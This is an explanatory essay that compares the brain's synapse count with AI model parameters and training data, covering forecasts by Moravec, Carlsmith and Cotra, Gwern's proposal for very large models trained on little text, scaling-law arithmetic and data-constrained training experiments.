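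Counting only the language areas amounts to removing 95% of the brain. Adding up the areas a task needs uses the same formula as subtracting the areas thinking doesn't need, but the two methods treat tissue of uncertain function differently. Subtraction includes it unless there is evidence that thinking doesn't need it, while addition excludes it unless there is evidence that the task does. Because much of the brain falls into this uncertain category, subtraction tends to overstate the gap and addition to understate it.

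For a model that reasons as well as writes, 80 trillion synapses is a better starting point than either extreme. This figure probably includes too much, because these areas also help people find their way around and recall their own past. But it leaves out the cognitive half of the cerebellum, which would add 5 to 10 trillion synapses, and the visual cortex, which the comparison should include if the model takes image input.

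### How forecasters treated movement

Several forecasters have used the brain to estimate what human-level AI would require. Most of them estimated computation per second, which cannot be converted directly into a parameter count because it also depends on how fast the model runs. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 10¹² operations per second to process five tokens a second and 10¹³ to process fifty, although its size is the same. Their forecasts are therefore useful here mainly for how they accounted for the parts of the brain an AI might not need.

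Moravec subtracted nothing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and robot vision programs did something similar. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. He treated each one as reporting an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, which gives

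1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume, so he multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 to get 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by volume treats a cubic millimetre of cerebellum, or even of white matter, as equivalent to a cubic millimetre of retina. The cerebellum is about 10% of the brain's mass, so removing it would lower the result by only about 10%. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would change the result much more. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so the retina's figure would be multiplied by 1,000 instead of 100,000, making the result a hundred times lower.

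Moravec did allow for brain capacity that a task doesn't need when he checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate equally well. Deep Blue also searched far more positions than a human player does, so the two were not doing the same computation.

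Moravec separately estimated the brain's memory, which is closer to a parameter count. He assumed that each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte. A model that stores each parameter in one byte would need 100 trillion parameters to match that, so his assumption is the same as setting k to 1 and m to 0.

Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered leaving out the cerebellum and decided against it. He started with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, and allowed between 1 and 100 operations per signal:

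low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second

high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He noted that the cerebellum has a much smaller share of the brain's volume, energy use and probably synapses than of its neurons, so excluding it would hardly change a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

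Carlsmith kept the cerebellum mainly because he wanted a figure for every task the brain can perform, and some of those tasks, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, probably depend on it. This applies the same principle of comparing like with like to a broader goal. He accepted that many tasks of interest to AI developers, including language and scientific reasoning, might not require the whole brain. His decision therefore does not count against removing motor tissue from a comparison with a language model.

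Carlsmith also questioned Moravec's starting point, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object will be. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output signals would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave these results little weight, because predicting every signal is a different task from extracting the useful information, and because he was unsure how the amount of computation would grow from a few cells to a million.

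A larger danger is counting the wrong components. Carlsmith imagined estimating the power of a V100, an Nvidia computer chip, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Assuming one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Synapses may be a much better unit for the brain than transistors are for the chip, but an error even a small fraction of that size would matter more than the motor share.

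Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his figures in a 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation the training would take. Parameter estimates based on these anchors can differ greatly from the brain's synapse count. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, one anchor kept the brain's processing power but set the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as this anchor assumes.

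The genome anchor uses the size of the genome, without subtracting movement or anything else from the brain. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain but not what a person learns, so its size is a poor guide to how much an adult brain holds. Genome size makes more sense as an estimate of how much evolution had to find before any learning took place.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with anticipating the AI boom but considers her headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. The forecast depended not only on her brain figures but also on how quickly spending would grow and algorithms would improve. An error in either of those could have made the date too late, so the date alone does not show that her brain figures were too high.

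Byrnes reached a lower figure than Carlsmith's central one. He expects human-level AI to need no more computation than about one gaming graphics card provides, and the best gaming cards of 2023 performed close to 10¹⁴ operations per second. His argument depends on discounting synapses throughout the brain, not on removing the motor areas. One reason he gives for the discount is that synapses calculate as well as store. If the brain needs one stored fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to hold that fact, whereas a computer can read the same memory 1,000 times. In the formula, the discount lowers k and leaves m at zero.

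## Do AI models have too few parameters to learn as humans do?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the strongest case that AI models are too small to learn as efficiently as people. He thinks the brain's extra synapses help it generalise from little experience. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (June 2026), he proposes training models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words.

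The gap in data is much larger than the gap in size. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the same month, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, ignoring the small difference between words and tokens. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Fifty trillion tokens would be 250,000 times the person's total.

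### What overparameterisation means

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly. Many settings of the parameters then fit equally well, just as many curves can pass through the same three points. Some are smooth and predict new points well, while others swing wildly between the points.

Statisticians long expected very large models to overfit, which means matching the training data closely but predicting new data poorly. In practice, error on new data often rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent.

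Whether a large network finds a smooth solution depends partly on regularisation, which covers any method of discouraging overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training:

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient + λ × old weight)

The gradient measures how changing the weight would affect the error, the learning rate η sets the size of each step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that does little to reduce the error gradually shrinks towards zero.

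Gwern believes that current language models memorise too much. With an almost endless supply of text, a model can keep improving by storing more facts and statistical shortcuts, without having to find deeper rules. People forget nearly everything they read but cope better with unfamiliar problems. He also cites savants such as Kim Peek, who had an exceptional memory but could not explain many common proverbs. This evidence is weak, because many savants have brain abnormalities that could impair abstract thinking directly.

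### Grokking

Gwern's main example of a network moving from memorising to understanding is grokking. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small network on half of all possible division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The network answered that half almost perfectly within about a thousand training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

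Weight decay is a plausible explanation. Memorising each answer separately takes larger weights than calculating the answers by a general method. Once the network has memorised the training questions, its error on them can hardly fall further, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The network therefore drifts towards the general method.

Gwern doubts that weight decay alone would move a large language model far enough from its current solution. He suggests repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. A high rate would make the network take steps large enough to leave that solution, which he calls catapulting, and a low rate would let it settle into a better one.

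It is unclear how far grokking applies to language. A model can answer every question in modular division with one rule, but it can't use a rule to work out the capital of a country it has never read about. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that it is an open question whether language has rules as deep as those of arithmetic, though he thinks it probably does. The long delay in grokking may also be a sign of poor regularisation, in which case a well-regularised network could learn the general method without memorising everything first.

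### The isoperimetry result

Gwern's argument for such enormous models also relies on a theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke published in 2021. If a dataset has n examples, each described by d numbers, about n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters.

They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change for a given small change in its input. If the data include some noise and a model with p parameters fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and smaller factors,

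Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof assumes that the data have a geometric property called isoperimetry. The MNIST dataset has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. By this formula, a model with 470,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and a model with 47 million parameters would have one of at least 1.

A model that is not smooth can change its answer after a tiny change to the input. Image classifiers do this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Gwern takes the theorem to mean that image models are at least a hundred times too small, and guesses that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters instead of 175 billion.

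The theorem does not support this guess very well. It shows that small models cannot be smooth, but it does not show that large models will be. It also concerns robustness to small changes rather than learning from few examples, and the number of parameters it requires falls as the dataset shrinks. For 200 million tokens to require 100 trillion parameters, d would have to be 500,000 for each token, and nobody has measured a comparable figure for text.

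### What would the experiment take?

The amount of computation is not the main obstacle to Gwern's proposal. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model over 100 million tokens would take

6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²² operations

By the same formula, training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for 50 such passes. Grokking could take far more. The 100-trillion-parameter model would also need 200 terabytes of memory just to store its parameters at two bytes each, and more for training.

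Goedecke quotes an AI model's estimate that the project would cost 3 to 10 billion dollars. He also points out that the training run would seem to have failed until it succeeded. This makes the proposal hard to disprove, because its supporters could always say that a disappointing model was too small or needed more time. Goedecke notes that in four years of the yearly BabyLM challenge, where researchers train models on small datasets, no model has shown a sudden leap in generalisation. Nor did a model with 9 billion parameters trained on limited data. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were far too small.

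Gwern suggests a cheaper test that doesn't require building a model with 100 trillion parameters. Researchers could train small models on arithmetic and measure their progress on the hardest 0.1% of problems, where memorised shortcuts fail. If his method works, error on these problems should fall faster as training continues, even if the model does worse on easy ones at first. A negative result would count against catapulting.

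### How much data would infinite parameters save?

Patel's essay does not mention Gwern, but it contains an argument against expecting much from larger models. It uses the scaling law from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and the loss added by having too little data.

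Patel asks how much less data a model would need to reach the same loss if it had infinitely many parameters. He gives only the answer, a factor of about 10, but it can be derived as follows:

1. Training computation is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, raising N by 1% means lowering D by about 1%. This reduces the parameter term by a% and increases the data term by b%.
2. The best split is the one where these two changes cancel out, so a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ. The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term.
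3. With infinite parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1 + b/a times its old size without raising the loss.
4. If D′ is the smaller amount of data, B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ, which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The original paper found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to the same experiments and found a ≈ 0.348 and b ≈ 0.366, which gives a saving of about 7.1 times.

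Both savings are far smaller than the human advantage, which Patel puts at thousands to millions of times. If a model uses 250,000 times as much data as a person, an 8.5-fold saving still leaves it using about 29,000 times as much. Patel concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The saving is larger if the model starts out too small for its data. For example, developers sometimes train a small model on 2,000 tokens per parameter because a small model takes less compute to run. With the original constants, a model with infinite parameters would need about 80 times less data to reach the same loss as a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way. But most of that saving comes from undoing the choice to use a small model.

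Patel also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of A, B and E, which cancel out, but not of the exponents. If a and b were both 0.1, infinite parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. So the argument depends on whether the published exponents apply to the kind of training Gwern has in mind.

Gwern argues that they do not, because his method differs too much from those that existing scaling laws cover. The Chinchilla law describes models trained on each text about once, with standard regularisation. It was designed to help developers use a fixed amount of computation well, not to show how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

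### Experiments with limited data

Researchers have begun to test this directly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person growing up. They repeated the same text during training and put no limit on computation.

With standard settings, making the models larger soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay to as much as 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1, and adjusted the learning rate and number of passes for each model size. With these changes, loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much data. This supports Gwern's view that very large models can learn from small datasets if they are heavily regularised.

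But most of the benefit had already been reached at 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues fitted this law to the results, with N in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is less than 0.04, so even an infinitely large model would be only slightly better. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was as good as a standard one trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an infinitely large model would raise this to 2.29 times.

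The exponent of 1.02 is three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla law, so performance improved faster with model size but also levelled off sooner. With this exponent and the one of about 0.235 that Kim and colleagues found for data, Patel's formula gives a saving of only 2.4 times. The calculation is rough because their models repeated the data, but it suggests that better regularisation would not make infinite parameters more valuable.

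Ensembles reduced the amount of training data needed by more than larger single models did. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately, in this case on the same text. In NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by the AI research group Q Labs, entrants train on a fixed set of 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total did as well as a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

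| Method | Total parameters | Unique tokens | Data saved compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one large model | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.09 times |
| The same, extrapolated | infinite | 200 million | 2.29 times |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 7 billion | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| The same, extrapolated to infinitely many infinite models | infinite | 200 million | 5.17 times |
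| NanoGPT Slowrun ensemble | 18 billion | 100 million | 10 times |

The Slowrun figure is self-reported, and the two groups used different baselines, so their savings are not directly comparable with each other or with Patel's 8.5-fold saving, which starts from a compute-optimal model. Even multiplying the 8.5-fold and tenfold savings, which would count some of the benefit of size twice, would give only an 85-fold saving. A model trained on 250,000 times as much data as a person would then still need about 2,900 times as much.

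A small model may also get these gains from an ensemble that is used only during training. Kim and colleagues used text from an ensemble of eight models, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, to help train a single 300-million-parameter model. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models benefited more from extra data, in experiments with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla law instead predicts that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount for small and large models, because it adds separate terms for parameters and data. Patel's calculation uses this additive form, so his factor of 10 may not hold for training on limited data.

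The law that Xu and colleagues propose instead still sets a limit on what parameters can do. For an infinitely large model trained on U billion unique tokens, it gives

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

The loss is 3.06 with 200 million tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. No number of parameters can close that difference, at least with these training methods. Hiding random words in the training text, which discourages a model from relying on memorised details, helped only about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data.

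The trained models were also far from human ability. Xu and colleagues tested models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, about as many words as a child hears by the age of 12 or 13. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, the models scored about 28%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 95% for people. On easy school science questions, they scored 38 to 39%, where guessing would also give 25%.

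Gwern is therefore right that a law for compute-optimal training does not limit every other method. But in the experiments, improvements were steady and soon leveled off as models grew, with no sign of the sudden leap he expects. The experiments do not show whether a model thousands of times larger would behave differently.

### Is loss a fair measure of learning?

Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected to measuring sample efficiency by loss. People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a model with a low loss has learned something that a person never learns from 200 million words. Another reader argued that a small improvement in loss might greatly improve a model's ability to learn new tasks. If so, a tenfold difference in the data needed to reach a given loss would not limit how much better the model might become at learning.

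Models can also learn some things quickly after training. They can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. A comparison based only on training data leaves out this kind of learning.

However, Patel points out that developers still need a great deal of data to teach a trained model a new professional skill. Hundreds of experts may write examples and marking criteria for it. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This is better evidence of a gap between models and people than the comparison of loss, because it concerns how much training each needs to do useful work.

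Known methods can also narrow this gap. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on a set of tests, while a single version trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They reported a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, though part of it came from changing the training settings and repeating the data.

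### Does removing movement change the comparison?

The motor-control objection reduces the number of synapses but not the number of words a person has heard and read. With 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens, the brain has

10¹⁴ / (2 × 10⁸) = 500,000 synapses per token

Removing half the brain's synapses, far more than the evidence on movement supports, still leaves 250,000 synapses per token. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens has 0.1 parameters per token. The brain would have the same ratio only if it had 20 million synapses instead of 100 trillion. Even counting each synapse as only 0.01 parameters would give the brain 5,000 parameters per token.

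But these ratios compare the whole brain, or half of it, with only the language a person has received. Synapses for seeing and moving learn from sights, touch and the results of movement. The ratios should include both these synapses and the data they learn from, or neither.

Patel estimates that including the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The table uses 100 billion for all the senses. Its figures for the brain without sensory and motor tissue use the earlier estimate that this tissue has 46% of the synapses.

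| What is counted | Synapses or parameters | Tokens | Synapses or parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, all the senses | 100 trillion | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Whole brain, language only | 100 trillion | 200 million | 500,000 |
| Half the brain, language only | 50 trillion | 200 million | 250,000 |
| Brain without sensory and motor tissue, language only | 54 trillion | 200 million | 270,000 |
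| NanoGPT Slowrun ensemble | 18 billion | 100 million | 180 |
| Frontier model, on Patel's guess for its size | 5 trillion | 50 trillion | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 0.06 |

Removing the body from both the synapse count and the data makes the brain look more overparameterised. The ratio of synapses to data rises from 1,000 to 270,000, because the senses account for about half of the synapses that could be removed but nearly all of the data. No one has a good count of the data from movement, but adding them to the first row would lower its ratio and make the increase larger.

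The Slowrun ensemble has 180 parameters per token, within a factor of ten of the brain's 1,000 when the senses are included. But it doesn't seem to learn language nearly as efficiently as a person. This suggests that a high ratio of parameters to data is not enough, although Gwern could reply that the ensemble is still tiny compared with a brain.

Anyone who subtracts motor-control tissue from the brain's capacity cannot also use skills such as driving to show how little data people need. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. Both skills depend on that tissue and on years of experience with moving.

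### People who are blind or deaf

The data gap between AI models and people depends heavily on whether sensory data is included. A frontier model trained on 50 trillion tokens has 250,000 times as much data as a person if only language counts, but 500 times as much if the person's senses add up to 100 billion tokens. In the second case, a ten- to hundredfold saving in data would cover much of the gap.

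Patel and Gwern both doubt that sensory data explain human intelligence, and both cite people who are blind or deaf. Patel says these people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, despite receiving much less sensory information. Gwern says they do worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal. He adds that raw sensory data are highly repetitive, since someone looking at a computer screen sees nearly the same picture all day.

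Neither cites a study. Blindness is the stronger example, because sight provides most of the raw information that reaches the brain. If people blind from birth reason normally, most of the 100 billion tokens cannot be necessary for reasoning. But blind people still hear, touch things and move around, so their example does not show that a person could learn from words alone.

The evidence from deafness is harder to interpret. Patel suggests that people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. They overhear less, but signed languages convey ideas at about the same speed as speech, so a child who grows up among fluent signers may receive plenty of language. Deaf children who get little access to any language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language. This suggests that language data are important, whether heard or seen.

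Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language through touch. Children with spinal muscular atrophy have normal intelligence on average despite very limited movement. These cases show that people can learn without some kinds of experience, but none of these people lacked every kind. The senses and movement may partly substitute for one another, so sensory data could still help explain why people need fewer words than models do.

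### Other explanations for the data gap

Another common explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store a trained network. It holds about 750 megabytes, while a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes each, more than ten thousand times as much. He thinks evolution more probably found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from.

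The genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse in the brain separately, but it can still encode useful structure. A short instruction can determine many connections, as weight sharing does in image models. Gwern mentions that some prey animals walk within minutes or hours of birth, which shows that genes can produce working circuits for movement with little practice. Human babies take thousands of hours to start crawling, and there is less evidence of inherited circuits for language or reasoning.

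Prior knowledge helps people learn, whether they inherit it or acquire it in childhood. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that adults took about two minutes to finish a simple video game, but more than twenty when the researchers disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or enemies. In a similar, smaller game, a learning program with no prior knowledge of such objects did about equally well with or without the disguises. Much of the apparent human advantage at a new task may therefore come from what people already know. Patel objects that prior knowledge does not explain why a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens still needs so many examples of each new skill.

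Active learning is another possibility. Children can choose what to look at, ask questions and try things out, whereas a model usually learns from text that someone else has chosen. In theory, a learner that always picks the most informative example can need exponentially fewer examples.

Gwern doubts that children choose so well. He says they explore almost at random and watch the same video hundreds of times, and that as a child he spent weeks making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound. These are anecdotes, and repetition is not necessarily a waste. The best single models in Kim and colleagues' experiments read their data 8 to 16 times, and Gwern's proposal allows several passes. A child could also learn a lot by asking a few good questions and playing aimlessly the rest of the time. How much active learning contributes to the gap is unknown.

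The brain may also use a better learning rule than backpropagation. Gwern considers this unlikely because researchers have proposed biologically realistic rules since 1949, and none has clearly outperformed backpropagation in artificial networks. But they have tested these rules mostly on hardware and tasks that suit backpropagation, and the brain's rule is still unknown, so the failure to find a better rule is only moderate evidence that none exists.

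Changes to the rest of the training process can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. In 2024 Shengjie Wang and colleagues described EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict what will happen in a game, uses those predictions to plan its moves, and reuses old experience many times. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them, with a network far smaller than any large language model. It did badly on several games that require long exploration before the first reward.

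This is good evidence that a system far smaller than a brain can learn efficiently in a narrow area. It also uses more computation for each piece of real experience, as ensembles and repeated passes do. Developers of language models have had little reason to use that extra computation while new text was easy to get, so some of the data gap may reflect their training choices rather than a lack of parameters.
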